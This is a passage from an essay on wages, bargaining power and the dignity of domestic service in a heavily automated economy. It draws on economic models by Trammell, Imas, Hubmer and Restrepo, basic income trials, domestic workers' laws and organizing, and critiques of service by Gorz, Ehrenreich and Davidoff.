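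American household surveys showed a similar pattern. A household that spent 10% more overall bought about 12% more services, 8% more manufactured goods and only 4% more farm products.

These results support Imas less than they seem to, because "services" includes banking and telephone calls as well as nursing and teaching, and customers would be happy to leave much of this work to machines. Services also become less of a luxury as they take up more of the budget, since spending on something that is already most of the budget cannot grow much faster than the budget. When Comin and colleagues applied their estimates to the year 2000, 10% more spending meant 12.9% more services in Tanzania but only 10.4% more in the Netherlands. For the relational sector to keep growing in rich countries, it would have to be much more of a luxury than services in general. That may be true of private tutors and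 personal chefs, but Imas told Patel that economists don't have enough data on consumer demand to know.

Hubmer (2018), in *The Race Between Preferences and Technology*, tested more directly whether labor is a luxury, meaning that richer people spend a larger share of their budget on it. He estimated how much of the price of each of 373 goods and services went to workers, including those who made the parts and materials, and matched the results to household spending. The share of household spending that went to workers was six to eight percentage points higher at the 90th percentile of income than at the 10th.

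But the American labor share fell anyway. Hubmer used a model to separate the causes:

| Effect on the labor share, in percentage points | 1950–1982 | 1982–2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Rising incomes shifted spending toward labor-intensive goods | +4.2 | +3.5 |
| Cheaper equipment replaced workers | −3.6 | −8.0 |
| Buyers switched to goods that had become cheaper | −0.1 | −1.0 |
| Total in the model | +0.4 | −5.5 |

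The first two effects roughly cancelled until the early 1980s. Then equipment prices began to fall faster, and demand for labor-intensive goods no longer rose enough to offset the effect. Imas cites Hubmer as evidence that the income effect is real, while Trammell cites the same work to show that falling equipment prices outweighed it. AI would probably strengthen both effects, and the historical record doesn't show which would be larger. Goos and van't Klooster (2026), in *Latent changes in the labour share*, also found large shifts in consumer demand that offset one another, and concluded that AI need not make the labor share fall forever.

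Hubmer also finds that rising inequality contributed less than a tenth as much to the income effect as the growth of average income did. Concentrating income among rich owners therefore seems to add little to the demand for labor as a whole, although it does increase the number of maids. *The Income Channel to Labor-Market Polarization* gives inequality a larger role. In its model, richer households buy more from sectors that employ many high-skilled and low-skilled workers but fewer in between. This explains about half of the growth in low-skilled workers' share of hours between 1980 and 2016, and wider income gaps account for a quarter of that effect. The two findings are compatible because the first concerns labor's total income and the second concerns how employers divide work between different kinds of workers.

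Imas also cites spending data from 2022, when the richest fifth of American households spent 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth overall, and the ratio was much larger for restaurant meals, entertainment and education. He counts nearly 50 million Americans working in the more relational parts of the economy, about three workers in ten. That figure must include many people whom customers never meet, such as hospital accountants and kitchen staff. It is better evidence of how many jobs could become relational than of how many would survive once machines could do them.

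### How a mild taste for service could take over the economy

In nearly every standard model of automation, labor's share of income falls toward zero once machines can do everything. Machines come to outnumber people, and the machines' owners collect most of the income. In *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), an essay for the research group Forethought, Trammell objects that this conclusion is hasty, because plentiful machines also make their own products less valuable.

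He illustrates this with people who consume only machine goods, K, and human service, L. Their satisfaction is

u = 10(1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L)

where e is about 2.718. The term e^−K shrinks toward zero as K grows, so machine goods can provide at most 10 units of satisfaction, and service at most 1. These people like service only mildly. With plenty of machine goods and no service, they would have 10 of the 11 units they could ever get.

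Prices depend on marginal utility, which is the extra satisfaction from having a little more of something. Here it is 10e^−K for machine goods and e^−L for service. In a competitive market the two prices must be in the same ratio as the two marginal utilities, since otherwise people could do better by buying less of one and more of the other. The wage for a unit of service, measured in machine goods, is therefore

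wage = e^−L ÷ 10e^−K

The table applies this formula to an economy where each person provides one unit of service and machine goods become more plentiful. The labor share is the wage divided by the sum of the wage and K.

| Machine goods per person | Marginal utility of machine goods | Wage, in machine goods | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.7 | 0.1 | 9% |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 20% |
| 5 | 0.067 | 5.5 | 52% |
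| 8 | 0.0034 | 110 | 93% |
| 10 | 0.00045 | 810 | 99% |

When machine goods double from 5 to 10 per person, their marginal utility falls by a factor of almost 150. The marginal utility of service stays the same because the amount of service has not changed. People with ten units of machine goods would give up nearly all of them for a little more service. The labor share therefore rises toward one, even though people's preferences have not changed.

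In general, spending on something falls relative to spending on other things if its marginal utility drops by more than half whenever its quantity doubles. Any good with a ceiling on the satisfaction it can provide will eventually behave like this. Trammell's result therefore depends on there being a ceiling, not on the exact numbers in the formula.

Service is also a luxury in this model. If there are 5 units of machine goods and 1 unit of service per person, and average income is set at 1, a unit of machine goods costs about 0.1 and a unit of service about 0.5. A person with less than 0.38 to spend buys only machine goods. Someone with a very large income spends about five-sixths of it on service.

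Trammell thinks standard models hide this possibility because they combine all products into a single "output", which people can consume or turn into machines at a fixed rate. In such a model, labor keeps its share of income only if the economy needs people to build machines as well as to serve consumers. If robots can build robots but not replace a human singer, machines can multiply quickly while human service stays scarce.

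Even a high labor share would not guarantee good pay for most people. It might reflect the earnings of a few top entertainers, while ordinary workers' share of national income kept falling.

### Why Trammell expects the opposite

Trammell nevertheless thinks the labor share will probably approach zero in the long run. Natural beaches, minerals, historical artifacts and clear flight paths for private jets would be scarce in an automated economy, just as human time would, and their owners could collect the income that goes to singers in the model. Neither these things nor performance dominates the economy yet. Mining makes up 1.2% of American GDP, while wages in the arts, entertainment and recreation make up less than 0.6%.

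Some machine goods could also stay valuable however many of them there were. In a war or a lawsuit, each side needs more than its opponent, so it may keep buying weapons or legal research long after it has enough by any ordinary standard. Other people may never run out of uses for wealth. A philanthropist who believes in maximizing happiness might want to build happy artificial minds without limit, and many people would pay for extra years of life. In principle, one person who keeps accumulating machines and never tires of what they provide could drive the labor share to zero.

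Human service also takes up the customer's time. To enjoy a concert or a conversation, the customer has to spend an evening on it, and that evening becomes more valuable as other entertainment improves. Trammell represents this with a second formula, in which L is the share of a person's time spent with human service and N is the quality of machine goods:

u = (1 − L) × N(1 − e^−K) + L

An hour with a human is worth 1, and an hour with machine goods is worth N(1 − e^−K). If K = 1 and N = 1, the hour with machine goods is worth 0.63, so people prefer human company. If N rises to 2, it is worth 1.26, and people would refuse human service even if it were free. Trammell gives the example of driverless taxis, which he thinks nearly everyone will eventually prefer to a free ride with a human driver.

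The objection applies most strongly to performers and companions. A cook or cleaner saves the employer's time, but customers care least whether a human does this kind of work. A footman who stands in the hall takes up hardly any of his employer's time, and a machine could not serve the same purpose. Status service may therefore be less vulnerable to this objection than housework or conversation.

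Trammell's most important objection is that people keep inventing new things to buy. He imagines an economist in Mongolia a thousand years ago, who might have predicted that people would run out of uses for horses, cheese and tents and end up spending nearly all their money on singers. Instead, people invented cars and smartphones, which no number of horses could replace. In the first formula, the most satisfaction that machine goods can provide is 10, and each such invention raises that limit. If AI designs new products fast enough, people never get close to it.

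Coca-Cola illustrates the same process on a smaller scale. Americans drink far more soda per person than they did in 1940, but the original Coke's share of soda sales fell from over 50% to under 20% as companies invented hundreds of other drinks. If all the extra soda had been one rival brand, people would have tired of it and paid more for Coke. Trammell concedes that humans may be harder to replace than a soft drink. He expects people will still pay to watch Lionel Messi play football when robots can play it better.

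He also doubts that competition for status would keep up demand for human labor. Rich people can compete by hiring entourages, but also by owning sports teams, rocket companies or more wealth than anyone else. Those who compete through investment will get richer than those who spend their money on servants, so a growing share of wealth would belong to people who have little use for servants.

### Singers, doctors and billionaires

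Trammell replied in a comment on Imas's essay that the rich have probably spent a larger share than the poor on human-made goods and services since the Dark Ages. People are now hundreds of times richer, yet the share they spend on human performers is still close to zero. So the fact that today's billionaires buy handmade clothes and hire private chefs does not show that ordinary people will do so when they are as rich.

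Imas answered that medieval lords had few machine-made goods to choose from, whereas today's rich have many and still buy human service. He also considers performers a bad test. He told Patel that many existing jobs, such as a doctor's, combine some human contact with a lot of other work. If customers kept paying for the contact after machines took over the rest, the relational sector would be much larger than the market for ballet.

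The number of servants per American family fell as the country grew richer, which supports Trammell on the first point. A forecast based on comparing rich and poor households at one time would have been wrong. The numbers of doctors and teachers have grown with incomes, which fits Imas better. But until recently patients had no machine to consult instead, so this growth doesn't show how much of the demand is for a human and how much is for the treatment.

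The two also disagreed about owners who would rather accumulate than consume. Patel observed that Mark Zuckerberg hires martial arts instructors but keeps most of his wealth in Meta shares, although he could have the company pay out its profits and spend the money. Investment used to create jobs too, because people had to build the factories, but an owner who invests in robots that build more robots employs nobody.

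Imas thought most people accumulate wealth partly to win admiration, and eventually spend it on things like libraries. If owners had enough of what machines produce, the return on further investment would also fall, and they would have less reason to keep saving. He agreed that the argument fails for someone who simply wants more wealth, and he had no answer to the worry that a few such people could come to own most of the economy. Trammell replied that such people have always existed, but they never came to own most of the economy because they died and their heirs or foundations spent the money. Longer lives, or AI-managed trusts that follow the founder's wishes, could remove that limit.

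Imas's view seems stronger for the next few decades, when machines will still do some work badly and many people will own a little wealth. Trammell's seems stronger for the distant future he is writing about. His central argument can hold even if people still like human service, as long as machines keep producing something new for them.

### Wages limited by the cost of computing

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, also models pay after full automation but does not treat human service as special. He assumes that computers can eventually do all economically valuable work. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which the economy needs to keep growing, from supplementary work, which it could grow without. As computing power expands, machines take over all the bottleneck work. People may keep some of the supplementary jobs, but growth then comes entirely from adding computers.

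In this model, a worker can earn no more in the long run than it would cost to have computers do the same work. If $3 of computing power could replace an hour of a person's labor, an employer would pay at most $3 for that hour. Total output grows with the number of computers while the number of people stays the same, so the labor share falls to zero. As Fortune (2026) explains, people could keep their jobs without sharing in economic growth.

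This limit on wages applies only if buyers accept the machine's version. A family that wants a human nanny will not compare her wage with the price of computing, because computing cannot replace her. Restrepo's result therefore fits cleaners and drivers better than companions. But if demand for companions is small, people who lose other jobs will compete for the work and push down its pay.

*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) describes two opposing forces as automation nears completion. Fewer tasks need a human, but machines may make people more productive in the tasks that remain. For example, a teacher whose software prepares every lesson could teach more pupils. This second force is probably weak in personal service, because an attendant who looks after ten people at once gives each of them less of what they are paying for.

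Wages can also rise while the labor share falls, at least for a time. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that average wages in the United States could rise as further automation lowered the labor share. Trammell likewise expects that in the simplest models wages will rise after full automation, though he does not rule out that they could fall to zero.

### When a few people own the machines

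Trammell's first formula can also show how wages depend on who owns the machines. The following calculation extends his model and does not appear in his essay. In it, ten people with the same tastes have 50 units of machine goods between them. Each spends all of their working time providing one unit of service.

If each person owns 5 units of machine goods, the wage is

e^−1 ÷ 10e^−5 = 0.368 ÷ 0.0674 = 5.46

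Now suppose one person owns all 50 units and the other nine own none. Anyone who buys both things will keep buying until the ratio of their marginal utilities equals the wage, w. Rearranging this condition gives

L = K − ln(10w)

where ln is the natural logarithm. If the wage is still 5.46, ln(54.6) is 4, so each person wants four fewer units of service than of machine goods.

The owner has 50 units of machine goods plus his own time, worth 5.46, for a total of 55.46. His budget is K + 5.46(K − 4) = 55.46, so he takes 11.97 units of machine goods and 7.97 of service. Each worker has only the wage of 5.46, and the same method gives 4.23 units of machine goods and 0.23 of service. Apart from rounding, the ten people together want 50 units of machine goods and 10 of service, which equals the supply, so the wage is the same as under equal ownership. The owner uses about eight people's time, counting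 his own.

The workers are well paid because the owner has almost no use for more machine goods. His last unit adds only 0.00006 to his satisfaction, so he will readily trade several units for an eighth attendant, even though he barely values the attendant either.

This changes if the owner has a use for machine goods that never becomes less valuable to him, such as building an ever-larger space fleet. Suppose each unit put into the fleet is always worth 0.01. Under equal ownership, the wage stays at 5.46 because each person's fifth unit is worth 0.067 in ordinary use, so nobody diverts any to the fleet.

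The single owner, however, will no longer give up a unit of machine goods for anything worth less than 0.01, so he hires attendants only until e^−L = 0.01w. At the old wage, he would want 2.9 people's time instead of 8. The nine workers together would still buy about 2 people's time, so half of the ten people's time would go unsold.

The wage has to fall to about 0.077 before someone wants that time. At that wage, the owner wants −ln(0.00077) = 7.17 units of service. Each worker buys 0.053 units of machine goods and 0.31 of service, so total demand for service is 7.17 + (9 × 0.31), or about 10.

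| Who owns the machines | Does the owner have an unlimited use for them? | Wage | Service each owner uses | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone equally | No | 5.46 | 1 | 52% |
| One person in ten | No | 5.46 | 7.97 | 52% |
| Everyone equally | Yes | 5.46 | 1 | 52% |
| One person in ten | Yes | 0.077 | 7.17 | 1.5% |

Between the second and fourth rows, the owner's staff shrinks by only a tenth, but pay falls by a factor of about 70. A society could therefore have many servants whether their wages were good or terrible.

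Economic growth would not help the workers in the last row. If the owner had a hundred times as many machine goods, he would put all the extra ones into his fleet, and the wage would stay at 0.077. Under equal ownership, the same growth would raise the wage from 5.46 to about 37, while the labor share fell from 52% to 7%. This is the outcome Trammell describes, with the labor share heading toward zero, but nobody would be poor, and people would get most of their income from their machines.

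The example sets no limit on how many attendants one person can enjoy, so even an eighth is worth a very small amount to the owner. If he could use no more than five people's time, the wage would fall to about 0.06 even without the space fleet. Lower pay would not lead him to hire a sixth attendant, and poorer workers would buy less service from one another. The wage would keep falling until workers preferred one another's services to the few machine goods they could earn by serving him. Good pay in a servant economy may therefore depend on owners wanting almost unlimited service.

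The calculation also assumes that people sell all their working time at whatever wage they can get. If each of the nine workers owned one of the 50 units, the wage in the last row would rise from 0.077 to 0.20. They would already have something to live on, so they would keep more of their time for one another, and the owner would have to pay more for the rest.

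## Bargaining power: what sets a servant's pay and treatment

In Trammell's model, everyone pays the same market wage for service, but a real nanny bargains with one family at a time. Her pay depends on how well she and the family could each manage without the other. Her treatment does too, because a worker who can afford to leave can refuse long hours and doesn't have to tolerate as much rudeness.

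### A family bargains with a nanny

Suppose a family would pay a nanny up to $60,000 a year if it had no other way to get childcare. She could earn $30,000 in an office job she would like equally well. Both sides gain from any pay between these figures, and if they split the gain equally, she gets $45,000.

A good machine lowers the most a family will pay a nanny, even if the family prefers her. Suppose the family would pay a nanny up to $60,000 a year if there were no machine. A machine costs $20,000 a year, and the family values its care at $40,000. Because the family would gain $20,000 by using the machine, it will hire the nanny only if it gains at least that much from her, so it will pay her no more than $40,000. If it valued the machine's care as highly as hers, it would pay her no more than the machine's price of $20,000.

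When office and factory jobs disappear, the lowest pay a servant will accept falls. Suppose her relatives give her $6,000 a year whether or not she works, and she dislikes service enough to do it only if it at least doubles her income. She will then serve for $6,000 a year. If the government also pays everyone $15,000 a year, she has $21,000 without working and will demand at least another $21,000 to serve.

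| The nanny's alternative | Least she will accept | Pay, no useful machine | Pay, worse machine | Pay, equally good machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office job | $30,000 | $45,000 | $35,000 | Not hired |
| Relatives' support only | $6,000 | $33,000 | $23,000 | $13,000 |
| Relatives' support and public income | $21,000 | $40,500 | $30,500 | Not hired |

In the first two pay columns, losing the office job costs her $12,000, and the public income replaces $7,500 of that. If the machine is as good as she is, the public income makes her lose the job but still leaves her better off. She has $21,000 and her time is free, whereas without the public income she works all year and has $19,000, including her relatives' money.

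A public income that everyone keeps affects a servant's pay differently from unemployment benefit. She gets the $15,000 whether she serves or not, so she gives up none of it by taking the job. It raises the pay she asks for only because extra money matters less to someone who already has some, so the unpleasantness of the work counts for more. If the government stopped paying when she found a job, she would hold out for $36,000, because the family would also have to replace the lost benefit. This would raise her pay if she was hired but price her out of more jobs. Interwar British officials lowered the pay unemployed women would hold out for by making it harder for them to claim benefit.

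The two sides need not divide the difference evenly. A family that needs someone by Monday will concede more, and so will a woman whose rent is due. If a hundred equally suitable women with no other work apply for the post, one of them will take it for $6,000.

### What people would need to stop working

In *What is Work For?*, Jacobs (2026) surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India in June and July 2026. Those with jobs said whether they would quit for a guaranteed income, rising in steps from 60% to 120% of their current pay. A slight majority would quit for 80% or less, and about three-quarters would quit for 100%. One in five would stay even for 120%.

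In Jacobs's model, the income a person needs in order to quit is their current pay plus the money value of everything else about the job, compared with life outside it. A nanny who earns $33,000 and would give up $3,000 a year to stay with the child needs $36,000 to leave. A footman on the same pay would leave for $24,000 if he would give up $9,000 to stop wearing livery. Although 81% of the people surveyed were satisfied with their jobs, most would quit for less than their current pay.

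These answers are only a rough guide to what servants would do. Nobody actually had to quit, and the survey did not test offers below 60%. Most of the Indian respondents were graduates in office jobs. Jacobs gives no separate figures for domestic workers, who may have more reason to leave than most.

People who thought AI was likely to replace them asked for slightly less to quit. Jacobs cannot tell whether the fear lowered the amount they asked for or whether pessimistic people ask for less anyway. If fear does lower it, workers might accept poor terms even before the other jobs have gone.

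Experiments with real money show smaller effects. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) studied 1,000 low-income Americans who received $1,000 a month for three years and 2,000 who received $50. The larger payment reduced the share in work by 3.9 percentage points and working time by one or two hours a week. Its recipients who were out of work stayed out for an average of 8.6 months, compared with 7.8 months for those receiving $50.

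So the money enabled some people to refuse work, but it did not get them better jobs. Vivalt and colleagues found no improvement in working conditions and could rule out an hourly wage increase of more than 60 cents. They also found no clear change in the lowest pay that recipients said they would accept. OpenResearch's *Key Findings*, which summarizes earlier estimates from the same experiment, reports that job seekers who got the money were 5.5 percentage points more likely to insist on interesting or meaningful work. The researchers tested so many outcomes that this difference could be due to chance.

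Results from other trials differ. In *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots*, Corinth and Mayhew (2026) found that employment rose by an average of 0.8 points across 30 randomized American trials, but fell by an average of 3.2 points in the four largest. They warn that most of the trials were small and lost many participants, and that even the best took place during the pandemic or soon afterward.

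None of these trials tests how a public income would affect servants' pay, because only a few people in each place received the money. If a recipient refused a job, the employer could hire someone else at the old wage. If every applicant received the payment, employers would have to offer more or do without. A permanent payment that covered living costs would probably also lead more people to refuse work than $1,000 a month for three years did.

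### Why servants rarely bargain together

Workers with poor alternatives can sometimes get better pay by striking, but servants find this unusually hard. They work alone in separate houses, and WIEGO notes that hardly any associations represent their employers, so a union often has nobody to negotiate with. Live-in workers have little free time or privacy for meetings. A servant who complains may lose her reference and with it her next job, and one who has raised a family's children may not want to leave them.

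The law often makes organizing harder. *Mapping domestic workers' organizing globally* (2020) reports that many countries exclude domestic workers from laws that protect the right to organize. The United States has excluded them since the New Deal.

Atlanta's laundresses had fewer of these problems. Most were Black women who washed clothes away from their customers' houses, often together. The historian Tera Hunter told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that laundresses often led the organizing because they didn't spend long hours under a white woman's supervision. In 1881 a group of 24 formed the Washing Society, which grew to more than 3,000 in three weeks and went on strike for higher pay.

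The city council proposed to charge the striking washerwomen a $25 license fee. According to the Smithsonian's Searchable Museum, the strikers offered to pay it in return for a uniform scale of prices. They wrote that licenses would let them "control the washing for the city". Other domestic and hotel workers began to demand higher wages, and the council dropped the fee. The museum says this improved the women's position, but dropping a proposed fee would not by itself have raised the price of washing.

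Collective bargaining for domestic workers has lasted longest where an organization represents the employers. In Uruguay, the domestic workers' union negotiates with the government and the Housewives League, which acts for employers. Goldsmith reports in *Collective Bargaining and Domestic Workers in Uruguay* that the union has won bonuses for long service, extra pay for night work and full pay when an employer cancels a day. Italian unions have negotiated national agreements with associations of family employers since 1974 (Seiffarth, 2023, *Collective bargaining in domestic work and its contribution to regulation and formalization*). Such agreements are rare elsewhere.

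Apps could make organizing easier, because thousands of cleaners may depend on one company. In June 2026 the International Labour Conference, the ILO's annual assembly, adopted a convention on platform work. According to the International Domestic Workers Federation's *114th International Labour Conference* (2026), the convention affirms app workers' right to organize and bargain collectively. Each country still has to ratify it.

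### What laws have done for pay

South Africa provides good evidence that a law can raise servants' pay even when nobody enforces it. In November 2002 the country introduced a minimum wage for domestic workers, about 70% of whom were earning less than that. Dinkelman and Ranchhod (2010) found in *Evidence on the impact of minimum wage laws in an informal sector* that domestic workers' wages in towns and cities rose by about 20% over the next 16 months. The share with a formal contract doubled, and there was no clear fall in jobs or hours.

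The law probably caused only part of the 20% rise. Wages of low-skilled men in manufacturing rose by about 10% over the same period, so the economy was improving generally. But domestic workers' pay rose fastest in places where it had been furthest below the new minimum, which suggests that the law mattered. Many employers raised pay without reaching the minimum, and they raised it no more where a government labor office was nearby. Dinkelman and Ranchhod therefore doubt that fear of punishment was the main reason. They could not rule out that some employers gave workers less free food to offset the raise.

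One would expect this if families had been paying less than they were willing to. In the example, a family that pays $33,000 but would pay up to $60,000 will keep its nanny if a new law or custom raises her pay to $40,000. If an equally good machine were available for $20,000, the same rule would lead the family to replace her.

American state laws seem to have achieved less. New York passed the first Domestic Workers' Bill of Rights in 2010, and the National Domestic Workers Alliance's *What is a domestic workers bill of rights?* counts 12 states with such laws. Ham's *After the Victory* (2019) compared domestic workers in California and Massachusetts with those in states without a law, and with similar workers whose employers were not private households. Working hours fell in California after its law, but Ham found no wage gains in either state. Shorter hours help a nanny who works 60 hours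 a week, but they reduce her weekly income if her hourly pay stays the same.

In a New Jersey survey described in *Domestic Worker Inequities and Rights* (2018), most household employers were unfamiliar with the rules on their workers' pay and hours. According to The Nation's *Domestic Worker Bills of Rights Have Passed Across the Country*, workers are often afraid to use their rights, and states do too little to investigate violations.

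The international standard, the ILO's Domestic Workers Convention of 2011 (Convention 189), entitles domestic workers to the same basic rights as other workers. By October 2026, 40 countries had ratified it, according to Global Issues' *Four in five domestic workers lack formal job protections, UN finds* (2026). Ratification is especially low in Asia and the Arab States, and about half of the world's domestic workers are in Asia and the Pacific.

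Legal coverage has improved from a very low level. The International Domestic Workers Federation (2022) cites an ILO estimate that only 10% of domestic workers in 2010 had the same protection under labor law as other workers. Özcan (2026) writes in *It's time to give domestic workers the dignity they've earned* that the share covered by labor laws had risen by 15 percentage points by 2021, but that adequate protection for all domestic workers could take another 85 years at the current pace.

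Working conditions have improved less than the law has. Most domestic workers are still informally employed, and their pay has fallen further behind that of other employees. In 2025, 35.2% worked at least 49 hours a week, according to the International Domestic Workers Federation's *15 Years After C189* (2026). The convention has not given most servants much bargaining power, though conditions might have been worse without it. Governments, employers and workers met in Montevideo in November 2026 but failed to agree on next steps.

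### Who would have power in an automated economy

Nannies, tutors and carers might keep some bargaining power because a family often wants a particular person. A child who has known the same nanny for five years will not treat a stranger, or a machine, as equivalent. This advantage is limited because the family compares the nanny with the next-best person it could hire.

In the example, suppose the family values its own nanny's work at $60,000 and a stranger's at $45,000, there is no useful machine, and many strangers are looking for work. If strangers have no other jobs or public income, one will take the job for $6,000, and the family will gain $39,000. It will therefore pay its own nanny at most $21,000. She would accept as little as $6,000, so if they split the difference she gets $13,500, which is $7,500 more than a stranger would get.

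If strangers can get office jobs, hiring one as a nanny costs $30,000, and the family's own nanny gets $37,500. If strangers have a public income instead of office jobs, the figures fall to $21,000 and $28,500. The family's attachment to its nanny adds $7,500 to her pay in both cases. Most of her pay depends on what strangers could get elsewhere, so even a much-loved nanny would be worse off if other jobs disappeared.

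A servant's attachment to her work may also lower her pay. Among Jacobs's respondents, people who valued their work for its own sake needed a median of 90% of their pay to quit, while those who worked mainly for the money needed 80%. A nanny who loves the child may stay for less than she could earn elsewhere, and employers who know this may pay her less.

Ludie Delva worked as a live-in nanny in New York for nearly a decade, but being trusted with families' children did not get her decent pay. She was earning $500 a week for upwards of 60 hours, or at most $8.33 an hour, and did not know there was a minimum wage, according to Capital & Main's *'I Did Not Know I Had a Voice'*. She later used the state's bill of rights to recover more than $25,000 from two former employers, still far less than they owed her.

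Butlers and private chefs in very rich households have their employer's trust, but they also earn good pay partly because other employers want them. A sought-after tutor who teaches ten children, each from a different family, can drop a family that treats her badly and lose a tenth of her income, while a live-in nanny who leaves loses her whole income and her home. If a few owners held most of the wealth, even excellent tutors would have fewer other families to turn to.

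Interchangeable attendants would be in the weakest bargaining position. An owner who wants ten people in livery at the door does not much care which ten, and if thousands apply, pay will fall to the lowest wage that ten of them will accept. Better manners or training would help an applicant get the job, but would not raise pay if everyone else could acquire them too.

Very large households could make organizing easier, since 200 attendants who work for one owner can meet and walk out together. But a strike can raise pay only up to the point where the owner would rather do without them. Atlanta's laundresses withheld work that their customers needed every week and had no machine to do. If a robot like 1X's, at about $6,000 a year, could do all of a cleaner's work as well as she does, a union could not push her yearly pay much above that unless the owner wanted a human. An owner whose attendants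 walked out would lose companionship and some prestige, but the machines that produced his income would keep running.

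## Dignity: is serving other people degrading in itself?

Higher pay would not satisfy everyone who objects to domestic service. *The price of 'golden' exploitation* argues that the super-rich exploit their servants despite giving them large salaries and expensive gifts. Critics of service disagree about what is wrong with it, and some of their objections apply much better than others to an automated economy.

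### Work that saves nobody any time

The French philosopher André Gorz (1989), in *Critique of Economic Reason*, objected that servants' work saves society no labor. A commercial laundry saves labor because it washes a shirt faster than the customer could at home. So does a plumber, who does what most customers could not do at all. But a cleaner who spends two hours on someone's flat saves that person only two hours. People buy this kind of help when their time is worth more than the cleaner's. Gorz called it servants' work even when a company employs the cleaner.

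The usual reply is that the customer may put the two hours to better use. If a surgeon spends them operating, patients gain. In *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson makes a similar point about executives, who could not close so many deals if they had to answer their own telephones. She concludes that low-paid workers deserve part of the credit for what high-paid ones produce, and that the pay gap between them should be smaller.

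Gorz accepted that this could sometimes justify hiring a servant, but never completely, because the cleaner might have learned more skilled work and some of what servants do only makes their employers more comfortable. He blamed professionals for keeping to themselves good jobs that other people could have shared. Bruno Palier (2020), in *"Brains" and their "Servants"*, makes a similar complaint about today's educated middle class. He says they are more productive because other people cook, drive and clean for them, but they don't share the profits with those workers.

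If machines did most productive work, the surgeon's defense would fail. An owner who lives on dividends produces nothing extra in the two hours a cleaner frees for him, so hiring her only moves leisure from her to him. But wasting labor matters less when people have little else to do. A cleaner with plenty of free time and hardly any money might be glad of the exchange.

None of this shows that the work is degrading. Gorz's argument that it is relies on the example of a man who has his shoes shined in the street. The man could have done it himself in less time than he spends sitting there, so Gorz concludes that he is paying for "the pleasure of having someone serve him". That may be true of the shoeshine, but many people hire a cleaner because they hate cleaning or do it badly, and would be just as happy if a machine did it.

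### On hands and knees

The American writer Barbara Ehrenreich (2000) objected to the relationship between a cleaner and the person she cleans for. According to Segal, Ehrenreich found the idea of employing a cleaner repugnant because it was "not the kind of relationship that I want to have" with anyone. In September 1999 she worked for a cleaning company in Portland, Maine, for three weeks. In *The politics of other women's work*, she writes that her team cleaned about 60 houses and had to scrub some 250 floors on their hands and knees. Some homeowners stood over her with folded arms, looking for stains she had missed.

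A rival company, Merry Maids, advertised that its staff scrubbed on their hands and knees. Cleaners who worked for themselves preferred a mop, and a housekeeping guide of the time warned readers not to ask hired cleaners to kneel because they would probably find it degrading. Customers may have believed that kneeling got the floor cleaner, but a cleaner can do the same job standing up with a mop, so the example is a better argument for changing how people clean than for refusing to hire them. It also shows that being employed by a company, which helps Belgian cleaners, does not guarantee respectful treatment, since the company in Portland required a posture that self-employed cleaners could refuse.

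One reader of Segal's essay asked why having a shirt ironed at home should be less egalitarian than sending it to a dry cleaner. The reader added that people who share Ehrenreich's scruples still tip waitresses, and so get somebody else to manage the unequal relationship for them. This is a good objection if the problem is inequality in general, but a weaker one if it is personal power, because a dry cleaner's employee has many customers and never has to please any particular one.

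Refusing to hire a cleaner also does nothing to improve her other options. Another reader described a cleaner who looked after her grandmother, had children at school, and valued setting her own hours. This is her employer's account, and she might have told it differently, but she would have lost income if he had decided on principle to do his own cleaning. Jamie Draper's *Labour Migration, Occupational Segregation, and Equality* (2026) describes the same conflict on a larger scale. Hiring migrants from poor countries can make the world's incomes more equal while making relationships within the rich country less equal.

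Today, a household that gives up its cleaner will probably spend the money on something else that employs people, such as restaurant meals. In a heavily automated economy, it might buy goods made by machines instead, and nobody would get the work. Refusing to be served would then hurt workers more than it does now, unless they had a public income.

Christoph Bartmann, who wrote a book about Germany's "new servants", still thinks customers should feel guilty. In an interview for the Goethe-Institut's *Return of the Servants*, he recommends unions and cooperatives. His main complaint is that these jobs lead nowhere. That complaint is serious, but it applies equally to many warehouse jobs.

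### A job that claims the whole person

In 1973 the American sociologist Lewis Coser argued that the servant had become obsolete. Unlike most modern jobs, which take up part of a worker's day, live-in service took up nearly all of a servant's life. Coser thought people would accept such a role only if they believed it was right on religious grounds.

Leonore Davidoff's *Mastered for Life* (1974) shows how far employers in Victorian and Edwardian England took this claim. Servants walked out of a room backwards, worked in silence, never sat down in front of their employers and never spoke first. In continental cities, the maids of a whole apartment block slept together on the top floor. Developers left this arrangement out of the first London flats because employers feared losing control of their servants. Employers also replaced men with girls in the 1870s and 1880s. Davidoff suspects they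 did this less to save money than because men had become hard to control in the house, though she admits this is difficult to prove.

If she is right, employers were paying for obedience as well as housework. Most girls who became servants went from their father's authority to a master's and then to a husband's, so many spent their whole lives with someone who could give them orders at home. By contrast, Gorz noted that a farmer's daughter who went to work in a canning factory owed her boss nothing once the shift ended.

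Coser was wrong that servants were becoming obsolete, since butlers have made a comeback over the past forty years as the number of very rich people has grown. *Twenty‐First Century Butlers and the New Spirit of Service*, based on interviews with 26 butlers and the researcher's own work as a butler, finds that the work is still much like the old servant's job. Professional pride now does some of what Coser thought only religion could do. Butlers who came from luxury hotels treated excellent service as a craft, and some enjoyed being close to wealth and power. They also needed the money and wanted a secure job.

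Servants are no longer the only workers on call all day. Teresa Sullivan (2016), in *Work, Overwork, and the Work of Randy Hodson*, applies Coser's idea of "greedy institutions", which make unlimited claims on their members, to employers who reach their staff by smartphone. A lawyer who answers messages at midnight may have as little free time as a butler, but few people would call the lawyer a servant. Long hours are bad for both, so if service is degrading, it must be for some other reason.

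### What servants say about it

Most surviving accounts of Victorian service come from employers. The servants whom Davidoff quotes seldom sound as if they accepted their place. A former junior maid said that without the working class, the better-off people of her town would have been filthy, since most of them didn't know which end of a duster to hold. A coachman told his daughter that he would thrash her if he caught her curtseying to his employer. Others took pride in "my kitchen" or in brightly polished taps. Some retaliated by sulking, answering the bell slowly or leaving without giving a reason. Davidoff says nobody knows how many servants feigned humility and how many came to believe they were inferior.

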